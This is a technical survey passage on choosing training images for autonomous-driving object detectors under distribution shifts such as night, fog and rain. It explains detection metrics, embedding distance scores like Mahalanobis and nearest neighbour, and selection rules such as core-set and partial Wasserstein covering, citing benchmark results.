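# Data Selection Under Distribution Shift for Robust Perception in Autonomous Driving

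## Detectors, changing conditions and the choice of training images

In camera-based driving, data selection means choosing which recorded images to train a perception model on when there are far more than anyone can label. The choice matters most when road conditions differ from those in the existing training data. A detector trained on clear days can lose half its measured accuracy at night, and training on a few thousand well-chosen images can recover much of that loss. One family of selection methods ranks candidate images by their distance from the existing training data and uses the labeling budget on the most distant ones.

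### What a detector returns, and how to score it

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class name (car, bus, person) and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network using images in which people have drawn and labeled the correct boxes, known as the ground truth.

Evaluations judge a predicted box partly by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5, provided the class is right, but as an error at a threshold of 0.75.

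Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes of lower confidence usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class in a single number. It is the area under the precision-recall curve after a smoothing step that gives each recall value the highest precision found at any greater recall (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025).

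Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five car boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The third box lowers precision to 0.67, and the fourth raises both precision and recall to 0.75. Smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero because one car never gets a correct box. This gives AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. If the fourth box is the displaced one from the example above, an overlap threshold of 0.75 makes it count as wrong, and AP falls to 0.5.

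Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. If buses in the same test have an AP of 0.31, the mAP over cars and buses is 0.50. mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so imprecise boxes lower the score more. Some papers report mAP on a scale of 0 to 1 and others on a scale of 0 to 100. Every class has the same weight in the average, however few objects it has, which matters a good deal for results in bad weather.

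### When the images change

Distribution shift here means that $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the probability of meeting an image $x$ in the training data and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ is the probability of meeting it on the road. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, sorts shifts by what else changes. Under covariate shift, the images differ but the correct answer for any given image, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same, so a pedestrian in fog is still labelled a pedestrian. Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs. Concept shift is a change in the correct answer, as when a new labelling rule counts scooter riders as pedestrians.

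A second distinction, between covariate shift and semantic shift, is more useful for driving. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change of style, such as lighting or weather, and semantic shift as the introduction of object types absent from training. Fog added to street scenes is a covariate shift, while lost cargo on the road is a semantic shift. Selecting images for fog, snow, darkness or a degraded camera addresses covariate shift, because the list of classes stays fixed while the appearance of the objects changes. Discovering unknown objects is a separate problem with its own methods.

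These categories are rarely separate in real data, as a recent measurement of the accuracy loss shows. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from Berkeley. They tested the detectors, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, ETH Zurich's dataset for adverse conditions. The table gives the mAP50 and the AP of each class, on a scale of 0 to 1, for YOLO11m. This is a medium-sized detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass.

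| Test images | Number | mAP50 | Car | Bus | Truck | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 3,563 | 0.682 | 0.831 | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.639 |
| ACDC, fog | 490 | 0.688 | 0.826 | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.573 |
| ACDC, rain | 1,661 | 0.517 | 0.784 | 0.299 | 0.499 | 0.488 |
| ACDC, snow | 496 | 0.516 | 0.835 | 0.260 | 0.392 | 0.575 |
| ACDC, night | 487 | 0.317 | 0.652 | 0.139 | 0.057 | 0.418 |

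YOLO11m lost 24% of its clear-weather mAP50 each in rain and in snow, and 54% at night. Night was the worst condition for all five detectors. Losses at night ranged from 50% for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, to 63% for DETR, which uses a transformer.

The 54% loss depends heavily on a few dozen vehicles. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet those two classes make up half of the average. At night, AP falls by 22% for cars and 35% for people. If each class were weighted by its number of objects in the night images, the overall loss would be about 26%. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things.

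Fog may also be more harmful than it looks in the table. Average precision for people falls by 10%, but a rise in the bus score, measured on only 23 buses, hides this drop. The comparison also changes the dataset along with the weather. Mahin and colleagues had no clear-weather ACDC images as a control, so every row below the first also reflects differences in camera, roads and labelling practice. The traffic differs too, which adds label shift to the covariate shift. There are about six trucks per ten images in the clear test set, eight per ten in fog, and fewer than one per twenty at night. Each detector was trained only once, so small differences between rows, such as between rain and snow, mean little.

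An experiment by Xu avoids the change of dataset and comes closer to the question of selection. Xu trained YOLOv5s, a small detector of the same family, on sets of exactly 40,000 BDD100K images, varied the share of night images among them, and tested on night images from the same source. With no night images the mAP50 was 31.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. With 5,000 it was 41.9, with 10,000 it was 43.4, with 15,000 it was 44.1, and with 20,000 it was 45.5. (The match between 31.8 and the night score of 0.317 in the table is a coincidence, since the detectors, the classes and the test images all differ.)

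The training set stayed the same size throughout this experiment. Replacing one image in eight with a night image gained ten points, and replacing a further three in eight gained less than four. So the value of an image depends on what the training set already contains, as every selection method assumes, and the gains from adding images of one condition shrink quickly. Adding more night images is therefore not a complete answer once the set contains a few thousand. The evidence is limited because Xu chose the night images by time of day rather than by a distance score, trained with one random seed, and reported scores only for night, which leaves the effect on daylight performance unknown.

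### The selection problem

Let $R$ be the labelled images that the detector already trains on. They normally serve as the reference set, the images from which a method measures distance. Let $P$ be the pool, the images available for choosing, and let $k$ be the budget, the number of images that the developers can afford to add. The aim is to find the $k$ images that leave the retrained detector with the lowest error in use:

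$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subset P,\ |S| = k} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{\text{use}}}\big[\, L\big(f_{R \cup S}(x),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

Here $f_{R \cup S}$ is the detector trained on the old and new images together, and $L$ is its error on an image $x$ whose correct boxes are $y$. The budget may limit labelling if the pool is unlabelled, or only training time if the pool already has labels.

Nobody can solve this problem directly. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) pose nearly the same problem for a planner, a model that outputs a driving path instead of boxes. In one of their smaller settings, they choose 100 video clips out of 4,141. The number of possible choices has 204 digits, and an exact comparison would need a training run for each. In addition, $p_{\text{use}}$ covers weather that has not happened yet,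 and the labels $y$ may not exist until after the choice. Dimlioglu and colleagues replace $p_{\text{use}}$ with a fixed validation set, divide the pool into groups of clips, and estimate from small pilot training runs how much each group would help.

Distance-based selection uses an image's distance from the reference set as a proxy for the unknown gain in accuracy from training on it. Computing this distance requires neither labels nor trial runs. The method assumes that unfamiliar images are useful, which is plausible when the pool contains images of snow and the training set does not. The assumption is weaker when the most unfamiliar images in the pool show a blocked lens or the inside of a garage, because distance alone cannot distinguish rare, valuable images from useless ones.

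### Why a random draw is not enough

Developers have to choose which images to label because they collect far more than people can label by hand. Collections of driving video can reach hundreds of millions of hours, according to Dimlioglu and colleagues, and Zhu and Yoon (2025), in *FrameScope*, put the output of a single autonomous vehicle at thousands of frames a minute. For *SearchAD*, a dataset from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, annotators searched 423,798 driving images by hand for 90 rare kinds of object and scene (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026). The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours before counting the reviews. At 2,000 frames a minute, one vehicle records that many images in about three and a half hours. Embacher and colleagues conclude that large-scale collection from customers' cars is infeasible without a filter to recognise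 the wanted scenes.

Most of those frames also repeat one another. A car waiting at a red light records the same junction many times. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem at NVIDIA when selecting from a pool of 2 million road images, as they describe in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. A method that scores images one by one tends to give consecutive frames similarly high scores, so it can waste labels on near-copies. Cameras with overlapping views also produce repetition. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that removing duplicate labels where views overlap left detection accuracy close to that of the full set.

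Mahin and colleagues point out that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets, and Embacher and colleagues list fog and snow among their rare classes. A random sample reproduces the pool's imbalance. If one frame in a hundred shows snow, 10,000 random images will contain about 100 with snow, and many of them may well come from the same few drives.

Most of the work described so far assumes that the whole pool is available before selection begins. A vehicle that must decide whether to select each frame before seeing the next faces a harder problem, which Zhu and Yoon call stream-based selection.

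### Neighbouring remedies

Several techniques other than data selection address the same loss of accuracy. Selection changes the training data by choosing among existing images before the next round of training, and it can leave the training procedure unchanged. Augmentation creates new training images from old ones. Domain adaptation changes the training procedure so that a detector works in the new conditions, often with the help of unlabelled images from them. Run-time monitoring checks each incoming image against the training data while the vehicle drives and warns of unfamiliar input.

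These approaches can be combined, and they overlap. Xu used CycleGAN, a network that repaints images in the style of another collection, to turn daytime scenes into artificial night scenes. For a detector trained without real night images, this raised night mAP50 from 31.8 to 37.9, more than half the gain from adding 5,000 real night images, although training CycleGAN had itself required 4,386 real night images. When half the training set was already night images, the same augmentation added 0.2 points.

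### The four choices in every method

A distance-based method starts with an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image. Haussmann and colleagues tried two embeddings, one with 160 numbers per image from the detector's inner layers and one with 512 from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. Two images can be close together in one embedding and far apart in another, so the choice of embedding determines much of what counts as unusual.

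How distant an image looks depends on the reference set. If that set contains only clear days, every night image looks distant. Once it includes a few thousand night images, most of the remaining night images may no longer stand out, which fits the diminishing returns in Xu's experiment.

The distance score then turns each embedding into a single number. Keser and colleagues, whose purpose is monitoring, compare several ways to compute it, from average similarity with all the training images to a statistical model of how the training embeddings are distributed.

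Finally, a selection rule turns the scores into a set of $k$ images. Taking the $k$ highest-scoring images can select the near-copies that Haussmann and colleagues warned about. Their system therefore separates scoring from sampling, so that sampling can favour variety within the batch.

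## How distance from the training data is measured

For images changed by fog, blur or noise, the choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of distance formula. Even a good distance score only roughly predicts where a detector will fail.

### From image to embedding

YOLOv10-m, a medium-sized detector, takes a 640 by 640 pixel image. The last layer of its backbone, the part that extracts features before the detector predicts boxes, outputs a grid of 20 by 20 positions with 768 numbers at each. Averaging over the 400 positions gives a list of 768 numbers, which can serve as the embedding $f(x)$ of the image $x$. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this embedding as a baseline, along with a longer one of 2,256 numbers that joins the averages from six layers. Early layers respond more to edges and texture, so they can carry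 traces of blur or noise that later layers lose.

The average is more sensitive to changes that affect the whole picture. Fog alters most of the 400 positions and can change the average a lot. A water drop on the lens that covers four positions affects only about 1% of the values being averaged, so it may hardly change the result.

### Distance from the centre of the known images

The simplest score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between $f(x)$ and $m$, the mean embedding of the reference set. It treats all directions alike, although the known images may vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

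$$D(x)^2 = (f(x)-m)^{\top} S^{-1} (f(x)-m)$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. It records how much each number in an embedding varies from image to image and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference images vary little.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has its mean at (0, 0), variances of 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. Image A lies at (3, 0) and image B at (0, 1.5), so A is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is $D^2 = 9/4 = 2.25$ for A and $D^2 = 2.25/0.25 = 9$ for B, which gives distances of 1.5 and 3. If only the most distant image can be selected, Euclidean distance selects A and Mahalanobis distance selects B.

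If the reference embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the distance $D$ also determines how rare an image is. In two dimensions, the share of reference images farther out than a given image is $e^{-D^2/2}$. This is 32% for A and 1.1% for B, so A is ordinary and B is rare.

The Mahalanobis score's main assumption is that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, and its main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix $S$. For an embedding of 768 numbers, $S$ has about 295,000 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate well from a few thousand images. If there are fewer images than numbers in the embedding, $S$ has no inverse. The usual fixes are to add a small constant to the diagonal of $S$ or to shorten the embedding first. Once $S$ is estimated, scoring is fast because the computation per image does not depend on the size of the reference set.

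Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings and disregards their lengths:

$$\cos(f(x), m) = \frac{f(x)\cdot m}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity. It needs no covariance matrix and almost no computation, but it assumes that the length of an embedding carries no useful information. Suppose the cloud in the example moves so that its mean is (10, 0), which puts A at (13, 0) and B at (10, 1.5). The Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances stay the same. The cosine distance of A is 0, because A points in the same direction as the mean, and that of B is 0.011.

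Normalisation can be combined with the Mahalanobis score by dividing each embedding by its length before fitting the score, so that a few very long vectors no longer distort the mean and the covariance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, recount that the Mahalanobis score did well on small image-classification datasets but was unstable on the much larger ImageNet. Later work found that normalisation removed much of the problem. They conclude that the score was sound in principle but the raw embeddings had an unsuitable shape for it. This evidence concerns classifiers, and normalisation can also do harm. If haze mainly shortens an embedding without changing its direction, dividing by the length erases the difference that would have revealed the haze.

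Using Mahalanobis distance on neural network features goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). For classifiers, the paper computed a mean for each class and scored an image by its distance from the nearest mean. A street scene has no single class because it contains cars, people and signs at once, so an image-level score for a detector has to measure distance from the reference set as a whole.

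### Neighbours, densities and boundaries

A single mean describes a reference set badly when the set has several clusters. Suppose half the reference images are day scenes at −3 on a one-dimensional scale and half are night scenes at +3, so the mean is 0. A dusk image at 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, which marks it as maximally familiar, even though every reference image is three units away.

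The $k$-nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(r_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the reference image whose embedding is the $k$-th closest to that of $x$. For the dusk image, the distance is 3. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) introduced this score for neural networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Its only assumption is that straight-line distances in the embedding are meaningful, so the cloud can have any shape.

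With $k = 1$, one stray snow image in the reference set can make many similar snow images seem close to the training data, whereas with $k = 10$ it takes about ten such images. Nearest-neighbor distance also requires storing every reference embedding and comparing new images against them. An exhaustive search of a pool of 2 million images against 12,000 reference images takes 24 billion comparisons, which is feasible offline but demanding for a vehicle's onboard computer.

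The Mahalanobis score can miss images whose embeddings fall between clusters, even when each cluster has its own mean. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, trained a classifier to predict gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and tested it on younger faces, down to the age of one. The embeddings of the younger faces moved into the space between the two classes and largely overlapped with those of the known faces. The Mahalanobis score failed to separate the younger faces from the known ones, but the classifier's low confidence made them detectable. Book reviews from later years produced the opposite result, because their embeddings moved away from all the known data and the classifier became more confident.

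Density models estimate how densely the reference set fills each region of the embedding space and treat images from sparse regions as distant. A Gaussian mixture model describes the reference set as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. With one cloud, it ranks images in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. With more clouds, it can represent day and night separately, but each one adds a covariance matrix to estimate, and someone has to choose how many to use.

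A normalising flow is more flexible and can fit irregular shapes. It is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation of the reference embeddings into a single standard Gaussian distribution. The density of a new embedding is the Gaussian density at its transformed position, multiplied by a factor for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space at that point. This method requires training another network, with enough reference images to do so.

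The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around all but a chosen fraction of the reference embeddings, without estimating their density. It scores an image by which side of the boundary it lies on and how far away it is. The scores depend on the chosen fraction and on the function that measures similarity between embeddings. Training becomes slow for large reference sets.

### Why the embedding matters more than it seems

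Training a network to recognise a bus in both sharp and blurred photographs tends to make the embeddings of those photographs similar. This helps recognition but discards information about blur, which no distance formula applied to the embeddings can then recover.

An experiment by Becker and colleagues shows how large the effect is. They applied 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels to images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Every row of the table uses a different embedding but the same formula, the cosine distance from the average clean embedding.

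| Embedding | AUROC, mildest corruption | AUROC, most severe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPIQA, an image-quality model built on CLIP | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| YOLOv10-m, last backbone layer | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| YOLOv10-m, six layers | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| ARNIQA, trained to represent image degradations | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Becker and colleagues' embedding, on YOLOv10-m | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Changing the formula made less difference. On features from YOLOv10-m, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.75 at the highest severity, nearest neighbours 0.79, and the best of the other general-purpose scores 0.86. BRISQUE, an older measure of image quality that uses pixel statistics and no neural network, did better than both Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours at every severity level, with 0.75 on the mildest corruptions and 0.83 on the most severe. For finding blurred or noisy images in a pool, a simple measure of this kind is worth trying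 before building anything more elaborate.

### Distance from a pristine prototype

The last row of the table comes from an embedding that Becker and colleagues trained to represent degradation. They leave the detector unchanged and attach a small network to several of its layers. At each training step, they apply the same random sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photographs. The training objective pulls the embeddings of these two images together and pushes those of differently degraded images apart. The two photographs share only their degradation, so the network has to encode it and discard the content. The objective also pushes slightly downscaled copies apart, so that the network also learns to represent small differences.

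The average embedding of clean images, $\mu$, then serves as the "pristine" prototype. With embeddings $z(x)$ and $\mu$ of length one, the score is

$$S_{\text{deg}}(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

Engineers choose a warning threshold using the scores of clean validation images, so that false alarms stay at a tolerable rate. Changing the camera may require a new threshold.

Much of the gain over ordinary detector features comes from training on degraded images. The training and test corruptions come from different software and settings, but both include noise, blur and compression. Becker and colleagues used the same features and training data to train a plain classifier to distinguish clean from degraded images, and it scored 0.85 on the mildest corruptions and 0.90 on the most severe. The contrastive training accounts for the remaining few points.

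The embedding carried over well to street scenes with artificial corruptions. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 without further training. The embedding did less well on photographs of real heavy snow, dense fog and heavy rain from three driving datasets, where AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 even though the researchers had kept only images with plainly visible weather. Adding artificial weather to the training data improved the results throughout, and in light snow it raised AUROC from 0.51, about chance, to 0.81.

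The method did not reliably detect artificial darkening. When Becker and colleagues darkened COCO images at five levels, AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance, for the first four and rose to 0.98 at the last. They did not test real night scenes, but the result is a reason for caution because detectors lose so much accuracy at night. The embedding also discards content, so the method can select a foggy image of an ordinary road but not a clear image of an unusual one.

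### Foundation models as input monitors

Another option is to use an existing embedding from a vision foundation model, a network trained on very large and varied image collections for general use. Keser and colleagues compared four of these models as monitors for driving: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO and its successor DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and Grounding DINO, trained to detect objects from text descriptions. They combined each model with five scores: average cosine similarity to all reference images, cosine similarity to the mean of those images, a one-class SVM, a Gaussian mixture and a normalising flow.

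The reference set was the training part of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in clear conditions. The unfamiliar images showed artificial fog, rain and lens flare; real bad weather and darkness, from ACDC; and unexpected objects on the road. For the ACDC tests, according to their preprint, Keser and colleagues added clear-weather ACDC images to both the reference set and the familiar test images. This reduces the risk that a score reflects only a change of camera, but some risk remains because both sets still contain Cityscapes images.

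The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that would pass as familiar if the threshold let 95% of familiar images through. A lower share is better. All the results use the normalising flow, and the four rows show one version of each model.

| Embedding | Light artificial fog | Dense artificial fog | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
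| CLIP, RN50x64 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Grounding DINO with a normalising flow gave the best results overall, but no combination was best on every test. The newer DINOv2 did worse than DINO on all three fog tests, so a more recent general-purpose model is not necessarily a better monitor. Real rain was difficult for every model. Grounding DINO flagged all the images with simulated drops on the lens but missed 35% of the ACDC images, where the rain is mainly in the scene rather than on the lens.

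For at least some embeddings, the formula mattered more here than in the COCO experiment. With Grounding DINO on street scenes with artificially inserted objects, cosine similarity to the mean missed 82% of the unfamiliar images, while a normalising flow missed 2%. With CLIP on real lost cargo, the flow was the worst of the five scores, missing 37% against 23% for the Gaussian mixture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier similarly find that the best group of scores in image classification depends on the geometry of the embedding. They predict suitable scores for a new network by measuring that geometry, without any unfamiliar images. Developers should therefore choose the embedding and the formula together.

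Foundation models were not always better, either. With a Gaussian mixture, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet let through 28% of the images with dense artificial fog, while CLIP's network of the same architecture let through 47%. Nearest-neighbour distance on the features of a segmentation network had an AUROC of 0.57 for that fog and 0.42, worse than chance, for simulated rain. A normalising flow using Grounding DINO separated the same fog perfectly. In the COCO experiment by Becker and colleagues, flows on ResNet features did no better than chance on mild corruptions. COCO is far more varied than Cityscapes, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they show that knowing which formula was used is little help in predicting how well it will work.

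### Distances between whole datasets

Developers sometimes need to know how far an entire condition, such as rainy nights, lies from the training data. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Domain Gap for Continual Domain Adaptation in Object Detection*, compute such distances from the backbone features of RetinaNet, a detector that predicts its boxes in a single pass. Their version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared distance between the average embedding of the reference set $R$ and that of the new images $T$:

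$$\text{MMD}(R,T) = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} f(r) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} f(t)\Big\rVert^2$$

This is cheap but registers only a shift of the average. If two reference images lie at 0 and 2 on a line and two new images both lie at 1, the averages are equal and the MMD is zero. (More general versions of MMD compare the images through a similarity function and can detect such differences.)

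The sliced Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It projects all embeddings onto a random line, sorts both sets along the line, pairs the values in order and averages the squared gaps. It then repeats this for other random lines and takes the mean. For two sets of $n$ images and $M$ lines,

$$\text{SWD}(R,T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{(j)}_{i} - b^{(j)}_{i}\big)^2$$

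where $a^{(j)}_i$ and $b^{(j)}_i$ are the $i$-th smallest projections of the two sets onto line $j$. In the example it pairs 0 with 1 and 2 with 1, which gives a distance of 1. Doan and colleagues used ten random lines for embeddings with millions of numbers. They also tried a third measure that compares how widely the two sets spread along each line.

All three measures tended to be large where detection accuracy fell. In one experiment, Doan and colleagues trained RetinaNet on 12,450 clear daytime images from BDD100K with four object classes. Its mAP50, out of 100, was 60.0 on cloudy days, 60.9 on snowy days and 58.7 on rainy days, but 49.3 on clear nights and 43.7 on rainy nights. They compared the pattern of these drops in accuracy with the pattern of distances using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns. The divergence ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 across three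 datasets.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each comparison rests on only seven or twelve conditions, and Doan and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Also, most of the variation in accuracy in BDD100K is between day and night, so a measure that only distinguished day from night would match the accuracy losses fairly well too.

The distances still helped save computation. Doan and colleagues retrained the detector on a new condition only if the condition's distance exceeded a threshold. On the four-class BDD100K data, this used 57% less energy than retraining every time and lowered the average mAP50 from 60.9 to 60.0. The threshold needs manual tuning because the range of distances varies between datasets.

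### Does the detector fail on distant images?

Selecting distant images makes most sense if the detector performs badly on them, which theory only partly supports. Doan and colleagues start from a theorem that uses the gap between two datasets to set an upper limit on how much a model's error can differ between them. A small gap can therefore justify confidence in the detector, but when the gap is large, the detector may or may not fail. The theorem also uses a different measure of the gap from the ones they compute.

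Two of the studies used ACDC, which allows a direct but imperfect check of whether distance matches the loss of accuracy. The best combination in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues classified only 8% of the fog images as familiar, against 35% of the rain images, so fog was further from the training data by this measure. Yet in the experiment by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m lost far more accuracy in rain than in fog. Night was both easy to recognise as unfamiliar and the most harmful condition. The reference sets and the mix of vehicles differ between the studies, but the mismatch suggests that selecting data by distance could use much of a budget on fog and leave too little for rain.

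Becker and colleagues applied 24 kinds of degradation at five levels each and compared how well their score separated the degraded images from clean ones with how much mAP YOLOv10-m lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so degradations that were easier to recognise usually reduced mAP more. The linear correlation was only 0.41. The score separated many degradations from clean images almost perfectly, even though they reduced mAP by widely different amounts.

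The ordering is also unreliable among badly degraded images. In the main COCO test, distance from the prototype rose steadily with severity for only 5 of the 19 kinds of corruption. For Gaussian noise and defocus blur, the average distance mostly fell as severity increased, although detectors generally get worse as images deteriorate. Becker and colleagues therefore describe their score as a warning of unusual input, not a prediction of error.

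Small distances can also be misleading. When Doan and colleagues added artificial fog to KITTI, the distances for the two thinnest fog levels fell below the threshold, so the detector received no further training for them. Its AP50 for cars was 89.1 and 86.6 at those levels, compared with 93.0 and 92.9 for a detector retrained at every level. Some of that gain may come from the additional training itself, but the distance did not indicate that any gain was available.

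Ranking individual images worked better in a test by Keser and colleagues, although they used semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, instead of detection. They ran networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and ranked the images by their distance from the training data. With the ResNet-50 network, the mean IoU rose from 43.6 on all images to 49.4 on the closest quarter, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two other networks showed similar gains. In a separate test in the preprint, the same embedding and score classified almost all of the Indian images as unfamiliar, including many that the networks handled tolerably well. The scores were therefore useful for ranking the images rather than for labeling them familiar or unfamiliar.

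## How scores become a training set

After the pool is sorted by distance, a selection rule determines which images to label. Simply taking the images at the top of the list can use up the whole labeling budget without adding one useful image.

Suppose a detector is weak at night, and the budget is 10 frames from a pool of 100. The reference set is ten clear day images at practically one point of the embedding space. The pool holds 2 black frames from a camera dropout, at distance 9 from the reference set; 8 nearly identical tunnel frames at distance 7; 30 night frames at distance 5; and 60 day frames at distance 1. The black, tunnel and night frames lie in three directions from the reference set, at right angles to one another. The black frames coincide, the tunnel frames nearly coincide, and any two night frames are 2 apart. The day frames are scattered around the reference images and lie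 farther from one another than from those images.

The table shows how many frames of each kind each rule picks. The last column counts the night frames each rule picks from a second pool. In that pool, ten unrelated oddities, such as a blocked lens or the inside of a garage, replace the black and tunnel frames at the same distances.

| Rule | Black | Tunnel | Night | Day | Night, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
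| Random draw (average) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Most distant | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw above a threshold of 4 (average) | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Greedy k-centre | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial Wasserstein covering | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Most similar to a night example | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### The most distant images

The simplest algorithm scores every image, sorts the pool and keeps the first $k$. In the example, it uses two labels on frames that show nothing and eight on nearly identical frames. The distances are correct, but the rule doesn't account for how many other images resemble a candidate or whether a model could learn from it.

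A threshold rule selects images whose scores exceed a fixed value, choosing among them at random if too many qualify. With a threshold of 4, forty frames qualify, and three quarters of them show night. That result depends on a lucky choice of threshold, though. At 6 the rule picks the same ten frames as before, and at 0.5 it becomes an ordinary random draw. The rule is practical for a continuous stream of video because it evaluates each image separately.

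Checking for duplicates fixes much of the problem. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi et al., 2022) describes such a procedure from Waymo, which works on detected objects instead of whole images. The algorithm picks the rarest detection. A person confirms that it is a real object and labels it in every frame where it appears. The algorithm then discards all other detections that overlap this object and repeats the process until the labeling budget runs out. In the example, the human check would reject both black frames, and choosing one tunnel frame would remove the other seven, leaving nine labels for night frames.

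### Coverage of the pool

Greedy k-centre selection, often called core-set selection, measures distance again after every choice. It aims to leave no pool image far from its nearest training image:

$$\min_{S\subset P,\ |S|=k}\ \max_{x\in P}\ \min_{y\in R\cup S}\ \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert$$

The algorithm starts with the reference set $R$, adds the pool image farthest from everything chosen so far, updates the distances and repeats. In the example, it first picks a black frame. The other black frame is now at distance zero, so the algorithm next picks a tunnel frame and then a night frame. Every other night frame is still 2 away from the nearest chosen image, while the day frames are only 1 away, so the last seven picks are also night frames.

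This works because the oddities in the first pool are copies of each other. In the second pool, each oddity is at least 7 away from every other image, so the algorithm uses its whole budget on oddities. The objective depends only on the single worst-covered image, so thirty night frames get no more weight than one photograph of a garage.

### Matching the missing mass

Partial Wasserstein covering also considers how many pool images lie in each poorly covered region. Kawano, Koide and Otaki (2021), in *Partial Wasserstein Covering*, start from two datasets: the development data that engineers already have, and application data from actual use. In the notation used here, these are the reference set $R$ and the pool $P$. Each pool image carries an equal share of mass, which has to move to images in the training set at a cost equal to the squared distance times the mass moved. The rule chooses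 the set $S$ that makes the total cost lowest:

$$\min_{S\subset P,\ |S|\le k}\ \min_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_{x\in P}\sum_{y\in R\cup S} w_{xy}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{y} w_{xy}=\frac{1}{|P|},\qquad \sum_{x} w_{xy}\le\frac{1}{|R|}$$

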